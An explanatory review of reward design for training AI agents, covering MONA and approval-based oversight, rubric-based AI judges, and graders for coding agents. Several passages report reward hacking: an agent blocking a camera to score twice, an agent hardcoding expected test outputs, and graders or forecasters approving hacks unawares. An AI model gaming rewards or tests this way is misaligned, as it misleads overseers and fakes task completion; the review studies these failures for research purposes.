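2. **The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent.** They assume that the agent will carry on with the task, but don't observe what it does. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing and executing one, so this leaves the agent more freedom.
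3. **The overseer asks a more powerful predictor.** This could be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. The overseer now has to trust the predictor to care about the right things.
4. **The overseer finishes the task, for real or in a simulator, and grades the action by the result.** This prevents hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. It doesn't prevent hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing unawares.
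5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer grades the action by the result.** If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is imperfect, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. **The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer repeats the calculation that ordinary training would have done.** The result is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

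The main language-model experiments used the second construction, which the researchers expect will often be the right choice. The frozen-model test in the loan task is an example of the fourth, with the frozen model in place of the overseer.

The third danger is the least obvious because nobody carries out the action to see its result. Suppose a prediction market forecasts how well a loan summary will do. Traders may notice that the summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high reward without explaining why. The overseer then approves a hack without understanding it, so a sufficiently good forecast can do the same harm as the observed result. Farquhar and colleagues still list prediction markets among the useful sources of approval, so the decision to use one depends on whether the overseer can trust the forecasters to report a hack.

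In the comments on the blog post, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate consequence of each action, mainly to avoid silly errors. For example, an overseer might carelessly approve of clicking "Menu" on a restaurant's website when the agent is supposed to book a table. Once the menu appears, the mistake is obvious, and the overseer can approve of going back. Shah considers this mostly safe because the overseer sees the result of only one step. In practice, its safety must depend on how much can happen in a step.

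Step size is also a design decision. The researchers advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while staying well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. That might allow quite long steps for a weak agent, but the safe size for a very capable one could be small, and nobody knows how small.

### Replacing the exact overseer with a learned one

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to map this scale by experiment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a small start. Heath, an independent researcher, first examined the data the original team had released for the box-pushing task. In those data, ordinary training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%. For MONA with exact approval, the corresponding figures were 0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast, but it isn't an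 independent repetition of the experiment because the figures come from the original runs.

The new part replaced the exact approval with a learned approver, which Heath built from two simple classifiers trained on sampled steps. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

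The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps in the environment, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings with a single random seed. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes can't block a camera and score twice, so the absence of hacking is very weak evidence that the training method prevents it. More training could produce a competent agent or bring the hack back.

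The setup also gave the approver knowledge of the hack that a real overseer may lack, since somebody has to label examples of hacking to train a classifier that recognizes it. MONA's main attraction is that it should work against hacks that nobody has identified. A fairer test would use an approver that had never seen the camera trick and train the agent long enough to find it.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

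A MONA agent will almost always score lower than an ordinarily trained agent on the reward that ordinary training maximizes, because MONA doesn't maximize that reward. Whether the agent is actually worse at the task depends on how accurate the reward is. On the Python exercises, where the reward was easy to exploit, the MONA agent wrote better programs. In Go, where the reward is exact, a MONA agent would probably have missed AlphaGo's famous move.

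*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) studies the decision procedures that transformer models learn from interaction. It rewards each step for progress in a verifier's beliefs and varies how much later progress also counts towards that step. When no later progress counted, the trained models ranked some actions in the wrong order in every setting tested, and ended up closer to simpler procedures than to the optimal planner. This isn't a test of MONA, because the step reward measured progress so far and contained no overseer's estimate of future usefulness, but it shows that short-sighted training can produce poor planning when the reward lacks such an estimate.

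An agent trained with MONA can still hack the reward within a single step. In some runs on the Python exercises, the MONA agent wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. It could see the tests at the second step, so it needed no preparation at the first. The penalty for long code eventually removed the incentive to do this, but that was an ordinary fix to the reward, of the kind developers make when they notice a cheat.

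Farquhar and colleagues think the trade is worthwhile because a single action is easier to evaluate than a long trajectory, and a hack that fits into one step is likely to do less harm. Both reasons, like Christiano's defence of keeping actions small, are weaker when a coding agent makes large edits.

MONA is meant for much more capable agents, whose overseers can no longer count on spotting reward hacking. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and repair reward hacking in those systems before it did serious harm. They advised better monitoring first, except where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compared ordinary training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.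 Such training may remove the bad behaviour that the monitor can see and keep the rest.

### Whether MONA is just reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn early language models into helpful chatbots. People rate or compare single responses, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that people rate highly. Each response is typically one step with its own grade, and raters judge it without waiting to see what the user does with the advice. Readers of the MONA paper have therefore asked whether MONA is just RLHF.

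The MONA team largely accepts the comparison with RLHF. RLHF is also myopic optimization of human approval, and the team thinks it avoids multi-step reward hacking for the same reason. On this account, part of the paper's message is that developers were giving up a useful safety property as they moved from rating single responses to training agents on the results of long tasks.

The team sees an important difference from RLHF in that MONA can allow a limited amount of optimization against a reward from the environment, in addition to the approval. In the box-pushing experiments, the horizon sets that limit. A developer can choose a point between something close to RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning.

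Because of this similarity, MONA also has RLHF's best-known weakness, flattery. A model can flatter the overseer in a single response, so shortening the horizon doesn't prevent it. Stopping it requires the overseer to grade better.

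## How an AI judge turns criteria into a reward

An AI judge's rewards depend heavily on its developer's instructions. For example, the judge in MONA's Python experiment had no instruction to reward thorough tests.

### From a single number to a written assessment

RLHF traditionally turns people's comparisons into rewards with a *reward model*, a network trained to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. It outputs a single number with no explanation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, argues that reward models also tend to pick up on superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

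An AI judge replaces this network with a language model, which can be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt and no further training. A judge that writes an assessment before or while it gives the score is also a *generative reward model*. Writing the assessment gives the judge a chance to reason. Some judges write no assessment and answer only True or False.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trace the use of language models as judges back to 2023. In 2024, researchers working on generative verifiers and self-critique had models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Later researchers trained judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict, and many have since focused on the criteria the judge applies.

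A written list of such criteria is called a *rubric*, a term that comes from education. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric's criteria should be explicit, organized, separate from one another and possible to check one at a time. "Rate this answer from 1 to 10" doesn't meet these requirements, although many AI judges have worked from little more.

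The survey also separates rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the process. Process rubrics can catch a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, but they don't necessarily give each step its own reward. A criterion can concern a single step ("converts the units before adding") while its marks go into one total for the whole answer.

### Writing and weighting the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* shows the whole procedure in a simple form. Gunjal and colleagues started with about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions that had reference answers. For each question, a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read the reference answer and wrote a rubric. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

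The rubric writer labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. For the version that adds up marks, the researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the marks by avoiding the mistake.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends giving only about 150 at first. The rubric based on this answer has one essential criterion for applying the formula and another for recommending about 150. These criteria make the grading very concrete, but an error in the reference answer would become a requirement too.

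During training, the policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO turned the rewards into advantages. The researchers tried two ways of getting from criteria to a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion separately, and a program computes

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

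Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. The same formula works for a pass-or-fail software test, which can be treated as a rubric with one criterion. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads all the criteria and their labels and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10, which the program rescales.

### A research question with four criteria

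Suppose a research agent has to explain why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. The accepted explanation is flutter, in which the wind and the bridge's twisting reinforced each other. A common mistake is to blame ordinary resonance, with gusts arriving in time with the bridge's natural frequency. The agent makes four attempts, and the judge checks each report against a rubric invented for this example, which uses the weights above.

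| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the collapse to flutter (Essential) | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why the deck's shape made it vulnerable (Important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Says how later bridge design changed (Optional) | 0.3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Avoids blaming gusts in time with the bridge (Pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | no |
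| **Reward** | 2.9 in total | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Report A meets criteria worth 2.6 out of 2.9, so its reward is 0.90. The group mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.20, so GRPO gives the four reports advantages of +1.27, −1.53, +0.04 and +0.22. As with an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so all the searches behind report A get +1.27, including any that found nothing.

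Report D explains flutter in one section but gives the gusts as the cause in another. Despite this contradiction, it scores higher than report C, which is short and entirely correct. The yes-or-no checks are all accurate, but two less important criteria together outweigh the pitfall, and no criterion covers consistency.

A judge giving one overall score could notice the contradiction and give report D a lower score. Gunjal and colleagues found that their overall-score version did best, and they say fixed weighted sums may be brittle. But a developer can recalculate the 0.69 and can't tell how a judge balanced the criteria to reach an overall score such as 6 out of 10.

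### Where the reported gains came from

*Rubrics as Rewards* is best known for relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are for the overall-score version, compared with a policy trained on 1-to-10 scores from a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

The HealthBench gain probably overstates the method's benefit a little. HealthBench grades answers against rubrics written by doctors, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned the judge's quirks in training would also score higher on the test. The gain is much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers.

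A further experiment on HealthBench helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training with a bare 1-to-10 score gave 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference answer reached 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. Either aid alone therefore adds about eight points, and combining them adds about four more.

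The weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "is concise", also did worse than criteria written for each question.

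Rubrics helped small judges most. The researchers took answers that doctors had approved, made damaged copies, and checked how often each judge scored the original higher. Every judge did better with a rubric, and the weaker ones nearly caught up with the stronger ones. This makes rubrics attractive for training, where the judge may have to read thousands of answers in every round and a small judge needs less compute.

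### Partial credit and outside checks

Many later methods replace yes or no with a finer scale. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge give each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the judge give no credit, half credit or full credit. Language models are good at finding a figure in prose but less reliable at checking it, so for some criteria in this second method, the judge only finds the relevant value in the answer, and a program decides whether it is right.

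The rubric is often only part of the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric score makes up half of the reward, formatting and citations a fifth each, and the use of search a tenth. A report that scores 0.6 on the rubric and gets full marks for everything else earns 0.8, while one that scores 0.9 on the rubric but gets half marks for everything else earns only 0.7.

### Giving the judge an answer key

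A judge that knows no more than the policy may miss the policy's factual errors. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the judge a source the policy never sees. A large language model wrote questions from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, each with a passage containing the evidence and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria.

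The policy has to answer from memory. A smaller, *frozen* judge (one that training doesn't change) reads the answer alongside the passage and the rubric and awards marks for each criterion, with partial credit. Using a smaller model for grading saves money because the large model writes each rubric only once, while the judge has to grade 2,048 answers in every round (32 for each of 64 questions).

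After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available marks on questions it had not seen. It also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents. Those benchmark gains are relative to the original model, so they don't separate the effect of the rubrics from what any reasonable reinforcement learning would have produced.

Bhattarai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for splitting a grade into criteria. If the judge makes an independent random error of equal size on each criterion, the errors partly cancel out. The variance of the total falls by a factor of

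(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the bridge rubric this is 2.9² / 2.39, or about 3.5, so its four unequal criteria reduce the noise about as much as 3.5 equal ones would. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that errors shared across criteria don't cancel. This is a serious limitation in their own system, where one judge marks all the criteria in a single reading. If a confident tone raises the mark on one criterion, it will probably raise the others too.

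The hidden passage can also lead the judge to reward a lucky guess as much as knowledge, because it shows the judge whether a claim is true but not whether the policy had any reason to make it. In Christiano's example of the bridge that might collapse, the evaluator also knows something the agent doesn't. A criterion that rewards admitting uncertainty could reduce the incentive to guess.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

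In these methods, a fixed language model writes the rubrics, so it isn't trained on whether its criteria lead to good verdicts. Xu and colleagues built a system called Rubric-ARM that trains the rubric writer on this. It has two models with 8 billion parameters each. One writes a rubric for a question, and the other uses it to judge which of two answers is better. Both models earn a reward of 1 when the judge picks the answer marked as preferred in the training data, and 0 when it doesn't.

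Training the judge and the rubric writer at the same time would be unstable, because each would be adapting to a model that kept changing. Both models first learn the basics by imitation. They are then trained in turns, each while the other stays fixed. The judge goes first because the rubric writer's exploration adds a lot of noise early in training.

Xu and colleagues report that their system averages 74.8 on a set of benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better answer. An earlier system of the same kind, whose two parts were trained separately and only by imitation, scored 70.1. An untrained model of the same size, prompted to write a rubric and then apply it, scored 58.9.

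This judge compares answers rather than scoring them, so its comparisons have to be converted into a reward. The policy writes one reference answer and several others. The judge compares each of the others with the reference twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. An answer gets 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one, and 0 if it loses both.

When rubrics are learned from human preferences, a rubric is rewarded for leading the judge to the answer people preferred, whether or not its criteria match their reasons. If people tended to choose longer answers, a criterion asking for "comprehensive detail" would increase the reward. Learned rubrics can therefore bring back some of the biases of older reward models, although a developer can at least read the criteria and spot them.

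The approach also works for research reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared several sources of rubrics for training the same research agent. Rubrics from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave better results than rubrics from GPT-5 or from a model trained only by imitation. They also beat rubrics written by people, but those were general, so the comparison doesn't show how well an expert would do by writing a rubric for each question.

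### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric gradually loses its usefulness as the policy improves. Once all four reports on the bridge attribute the collapse to flutter, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the advantages. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore keep rewriting the rubric while a research agent trains on it:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes a first set of criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
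2. In each round, the agent makes several attempts. The rubric writer reads all of them, including the search results they found, and adds criteria for strengths and faults that the current rubric misses.
3. The judge scores every final answer on every criterion, with 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. The program drops any added criterion on which all the answers got the same score. It ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary and keeps only the top ones.

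If only one report on the bridge had found the official investigation of 1941, the rubric writer could add a criterion for using it. New criteria can also penalize bad habits as they appear. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies its sources word for word to get a better citation score.

The rubric writer and the judge draw on the searches from all the attempts, so they have more information than the agent had when it wrote any one answer. But ranking criteria by the spread in scores across the answers doesn't measure their importance. A criterion can separate the answers sharply without being important, and a serious fault that all the answers share produces no spread.

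The resulting model, DR Tulu-8B, averaged 53.9 on four research benchmarks after learning from examples and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system averaged 64.9. That is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, although all four benchmarks grade answers with rubrics. Its large lead over other open models is also partly due to citations, since those models produced none and scored zero for them on one benchmark.

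Rewriting the rubric could make it drift from its original purpose, so some methods keep part of it fixed. Shao and colleagues retain the first set of criteria throughout training. *AMARIS* (2026) combines a fixed set of criteria with an adaptive one. A language model reviews individual answers and looks for flaws in the rubric that may have encouraged bad answers. In one example from its instructions, the rubric rewards wordiness, and the suggested fix is to deduct a point from any answer longer than three paragraphs unless the user asked for more.

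### Matching criteria to reasoning steps

All these methods give one reward for the whole answer, so they do not solve the credit-assignment problem. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in mathematics by having a judge check each step of 1,000 solutions from a small model. Here a step is a numbered stage of a written solution, not an action in an environment. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, yet training would have reinforced them. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and training would have discouraged them.

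In SRaR, the judge reads the whole solution, decides whether each criterion applies, and also names the step responsible. Criteria come in three types, each with a fixed total to divide among its criteria: +0.8 for expected reasoning steps, −1.0 for known mistakes, and +1.0 for especially good ideas. In a rubric with four expected steps and two known mistakes, each expected step is worth +0.2 and each mistake is worth −0.5.

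The training program adds up the marks for each step and compares the total with the totals for the same step number in other attempts at the same problem. It adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the final answer. The invented example below shows step 2 in four attempts at one problem.

| Attempt | Final answer | Marks for step 2 | Marks after normalization | Advantage from the final answer | Total for step 2 |
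|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | +0.2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 | wrong | +0.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | right | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Attempt 2 got this step right but went wrong later. GRPO alone would have given the step −1, but now it gets 0. Attempt 4 made a mistake at this step and still reached the right answer, and the mistake is no longer rewarded. The marks for a step apply only to that step's tokens, as in MONA, but the advantage from the final answer still applies to every step.

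An 8-billion-parameter model trained with SRaR averaged 72.5% across six mathematics benchmarks. The same model averaged 69.0% when trained with *Rubrics as Rewards* and 67.3% with a strong method that used no rubric. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SRaR led *Rubrics as Rewards* by 2.75 points. The gains were largest on benchmarks with longer solutions, as one would expect if credit assignment was the problem.

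Xie and colleagues also report that more of the solutions were correct from beginning to end, 46.7% against 34.5%. This result comes from a single attempt at each of 30 competition problems, so the difference is only 14 solutions against 10. The evidence on pointless self-correction is stronger, since it covers 960 attempts per model. With a single rubric reward for the whole solution, the model repeatedly and needlessly rechecked its work in 48.1% of attempts, because this earned marks for diligence. SRaR reduced this to 26.5%.

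Xie and colleagues normalized each step against the same-numbered step in other solutions. Without this normalization, accuracy fell to 56.8% and the model began putting everything into one step. They tested only mathematics, with solutions that the policy had to divide under numbered headings. Comparing steps by number makes sense when solutions follow similar routes, but agents' trajectories are less regular, and the seventeenth action in one attempt may have nothing in common with the seventeenth in another.

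The judge in SRaR reads the final answer along with the steps, and its criteria come from comparing successful solutions with failed ones. A step's marks may therefore reflect what came after it, which MONA's approval rules are meant to prevent.

### Dividing the judge's verdict among tokens

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets grades for the parts of an answer without asking the judge for them. The judge reads the answer and replies True or False for each criterion, and the method measures how much each token in the answer influenced each verdict.

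A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Calculus gives the *gradient*, which describes how the probability of the verdict would change if those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying a token's gradient by its embedding and adding up the products gives an estimate of the token's contribution. The program converts these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1, then divides the reward for the criterion accordingly:

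reward for a token = the token's share × the reward for the criterion

Each token's credit is then its return-to-go, which is the sum of its own share of the reward and the shares of all later tokens. Suppose an answer in three parts meets a criterion worth 1, and the parts' shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Their returns-to-go are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, so the opening gets the most credit even though the middle contributed most to the judge's decision.

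The last part of the successful answer does even worse. If the only other answer in the group failed the criterion and got zero for every part, the average over all six parts is about 0.32. The successful answer's last part is below that average, so training makes it less likely. The return-to-go causes this effect of position, which would disappear if each token kept only its own share.

Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 44.5 on HealthBench, against 39.5 with plain GRPO, and it matched plain GRPO's performance in a little over half as many training rounds. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model from before training. Replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the score only to 45.9, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge.

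How influence is measured seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also tried two cruder measures, based only on the size of the gradient. On HealthBench, these scored 38.7 and 38.0, slightly below the 39.5 listed for plain GRPO in the main results. They report that both measures clearly beat plain GRPO, but the GRPO figures in that comparison are identical to those of the untrained model in the main results.

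Even a perfect measure of influence would show only what affected the judge's score. If an authoritative phrase causes the judge to rate a weak argument as sound, that phrase gets the reward. Computing the gradients also requires access to the judge's internal workings, which rules out commercial models that return only text. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that perform long tasks, but they tested it on single written answers.

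### What published training recipes disclose

DR Tulu's code, data and model are public, so its use of a judge is unusually easy to examine. GPT-4.1 writes the changing criteria, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini applies them. The judge grades only the agent's final answer, not the individual searches that come before it. Separate rewards cover formatting, searching and citations.

The coding recipes of Rufus-Air and Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 also give one reward for the whole trajectory, but only Kwai Keye-VL-2.0's uses a judge.

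## Grading the work of coding agents

Most coding tasks used for training come with tests, which take less compute to run than a judge and are harder to game. A judge is worth adding only if it can catch something the tests miss.

In the earlier example of the blank-date bug, the first and fourth of the four attempts passed. Suppose the first went straight to the right file and changed two lines, while the fourth reread the same files many times before finding a fix by chance. Suppose also that the second found the right file but suppressed too many errors, and the third never found the file. A pass-or-fail reward gives both passing attempts the same advantage and both failing attempts the same lower one.

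*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese phone maker vivo, argues that this teaches agents bad habits. If unnecessary steps aren't penalized, the agent may take more and more of them. Some tests also pass or fail at random, and others accept a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

### A rubric for each bug

In SWE-TRACE, a language model writes a separate rubric for each issue. A criterion can name the files or functions the agent should look at, or describe the kind of edit that would fix the bug. It can also cover how the agent works, such as whether it keeps rerunning tests without changing anything. For the blank-date bug, one criterion might be that garbled dates still cause an error.

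A reward model then reads the finished trajectory alongside the rubric and gives it a score *s* between 0 and 1. This model learned from pairs of trajectories. In some pairs, one trajectory had passed the tests and the other had failed. In others, both were plausible and a language model, MiniMax 2.5, preferred one of them under the rubric. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

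where s⁺ is the score of the preferred trajectory, s⁻ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 in the right order give a loss of 0.47, and the same scores in the wrong order give 0.97. The grader therefore learns to match a mixture of test results and another model's opinion of good working habits.

To train the agent, Han and colleagues combine the score with the test result:

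- reward for a failing attempt = (1 − γ) × s
- reward for a passing attempt = γ + (1 − γ) × s

Here γ is a setting between 0.5 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor that usually has this symbol. With γ = 0.7, failing attempts earn between 0 and 0.3 and passing attempts between 0.7 and 1, so every passing attempt earns at least 0.4 more than any failing one. The table applies this to the four attempts, with invented rubric scores.

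| Attempt | Tests | Rubric score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct fix | pass | 0.9 | 0.97 | +1.16 | +1 |
| 2. Right file, bad edit | fail | 0.8 | 0.24 | −0.70 | −1 |
| 3. Never found the file | fail | 0.1 | 0.03 | −1.24 | −1 |
| 4. Long detour, then a fix | pass | 0.4 | 0.82 | +0.78 | +1 |

The agent can't make up for failed tests by pleasing the judge, at least when some attempts in the group pass, but when all the attempts fail, the rubric alone determines which ones are reinforced. If the group contained only attempts 2 and 3, the mean reward would be 0.135 and each reward would be 0.105 away from it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be +1 and −1. Training would then reinforce the second attempt, including its bad edit, as strongly as tests alone reinforce a success. This is partly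 intended, since a hard task would otherwise teach the agent nothing, but it also means that a mistaken rubric does the most damage on the hardest tasks.

The fixed gap doesn't help with bad tests either. A patch that passes because the tests are weak still beats an honest near miss.

### Where SWE-TRACE scores single steps

In the training Han and colleagues describe, the reward model scores only the completed trajectory, and every step in it gets the same advantage. In the second attempt above, finding the right file gets −0.70, the same as the bad edit. Their abstract is therefore misleading when it describes "fine-grained heuristic feedback on intermediate steps", which sounds like a grade for each step. The judge that compares trajectories can also name crucial steps, but the program uses these only to decide what to keep in the agent's memory when a trajectory gets too long.

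Single steps do get scores at two other stages. Before reinforcement learning begins, a program with access to the hidden fix compares several possible actions at each step and keeps the best, which produces short demonstrations for the agent to imitate. When the trained agent works on a task, it proposes several actions, the reward model scores the trajectory so far with each one added, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score. These scores change what the agent does on that task but don't train it. The reward model also has to score unfinished work here, although it was trained on finished trajectories.

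Other developers also use a critic at run time. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes one that reads a coding agent's trajectory every five or ten steps and gives the agent feedback. In that system, only the critic is trained.

### What the rubric added

Han and colleagues tested two sizes of agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues checked by people. Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same agent, trained by imitation.

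| Issues resolved | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on tests alone | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Or reinforcement learning on tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| The tests-and-rubric agent, choosing among scored actions | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Training with the rubric reward beat training on tests alone by 2.7 and 2.4 points, and the agents used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. For the small agent, though, much of the difference arose because training on tests alone made it worse than before. The rubric reward improved it by only 1.1 points over imitation.

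For the larger agent, scoring candidate actions at run time added 7.7 points, about three times as much as the rubric added in training. It also increased the time per issue from 22 to 37 minutes. Running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing between them took 64 minutes per issue and resolved slightly fewer issues (69.9%).

The training gain seems to be real, because another group found it too. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method with a 14-billion-parameter model and got 39.1%, against 36.4% with tests alone. The rubric version needed 24% more computing time, but that doesn't explain the gain, since a tests-only run that lasted slightly longer still reached only 36.5%.

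Their breakdown of the failures is less favorable to the rubric-trained agent. It left a fix incomplete on about 21% of all tasks, compared with 25% for the agent trained on tests alone, but it introduced a new, unrelated fault on about 15%, compared with 12%. An automatic classifier sorted the failures, so the numbers are rough. They are consistent with a grader that checks whether the agent went to the right place and made the expected kind of edit, using a rubric that may not cover the rest of the program.

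### A judge that predicts the test result

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, do without a rubric. Their judge reads the full trajectory and the final patch, and answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the request. It runs no code itself, though it does see the output of any commands that the agent ran. The score comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two answers:

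score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

To train the judge, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Qwen and Claude models. About 100,000 were usable. They labeled these using test results, so the judge learned to predict whether the tests would pass. They left out tasks that no attempt had solved, because those tasks often had unfairly strict tests or overly vague descriptions.

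Most of the trajectories were too long for earlier judges of this kind, which typically had context windows of 32,000 tokens. Only 12.5% of the trajectories would fit in full. SWE-RM has a context window of 256,000 tokens, which is long enough for any of them.

A judge can do well on a common test and still fail as a reward for training. In the test, an agent makes many attempts at a task and the judge tries to pick a successful one. Shum and colleagues tested two judges that raised the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the judges as rewards, the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse.

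For example, suppose two attempts succeed and two fail, and the judge scores the successes 0.95 and 0.2 and the failures 0.9 and 0.85. Picking the attempt with the highest score gives a success. But training on these scores would reinforce both failures, because they are above the group mean of 0.725 and so get a positive advantage. It would also discourage the success scored 0.2, whose advantage is −1.72 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

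Picking a winner depends only on the top score, whereas training uses all of them. Shum and colleagues therefore add two measurements. The first is AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random success above a random failure. In the example it is 0.5, no better than random guessing. The second is *calibration*, how well the scores match actual success rates. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 should succeed.

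The unsuccessful judge's AUC was 0.095 lower, and its calibration error was three times as high. The two judges were also trained on different data mixtures. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the collapse was due to calibration, but it does show that picking winners is a poor test of a reward. Some kinds of miscalibration should be harmless here. For example, if a judge scores every attempt 0.1 too high, subtracting the group mean removes the error.

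For the main training run, Shum and colleagues added the judge's score, *s*, to the test result. An attempt earned 1 + *s* if it passed, *s* if it failed, and *s* − 0.5 if the agent never finished. Unlike SWE-TRACE, this reward doesn't guarantee that a passing attempt earns more than a failing one, because a failing attempt with the highest judge score earns as much as a passing attempt with the lowest. As in SWE-TRACE, the reward applies to the whole trajectory and reinforces every step equally.

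The agent trained on both tests and the judge's score resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. It also beat the tests-only agent by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. On those four, training on the judge's score alone worked about as well as training on tests alone, even though the judge doesn't run anything. With a poorly calibrated judge, the scores fell by a third to a half.

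A prediction of the test result can help even when the real result is available, because the prediction is a matter of degree and can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt when both fail the tests. Another reason may be that the judge has seen tests from about 170 projects, so an odd test in one of them affects its score less than it affects the raw result.

### Learning from the code people keep

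Programmers want more from an agent than code that passes tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tried to build a grader from what happened when people used coding agents. They split about 38,000 conversations between users and agents on OpenHands, an open platform, into about 152,000 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to when the agent says it has finished.

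The researchers measure success by *code survival*, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the version the project finally accepts. They could calculate this for only 4% of the segments.

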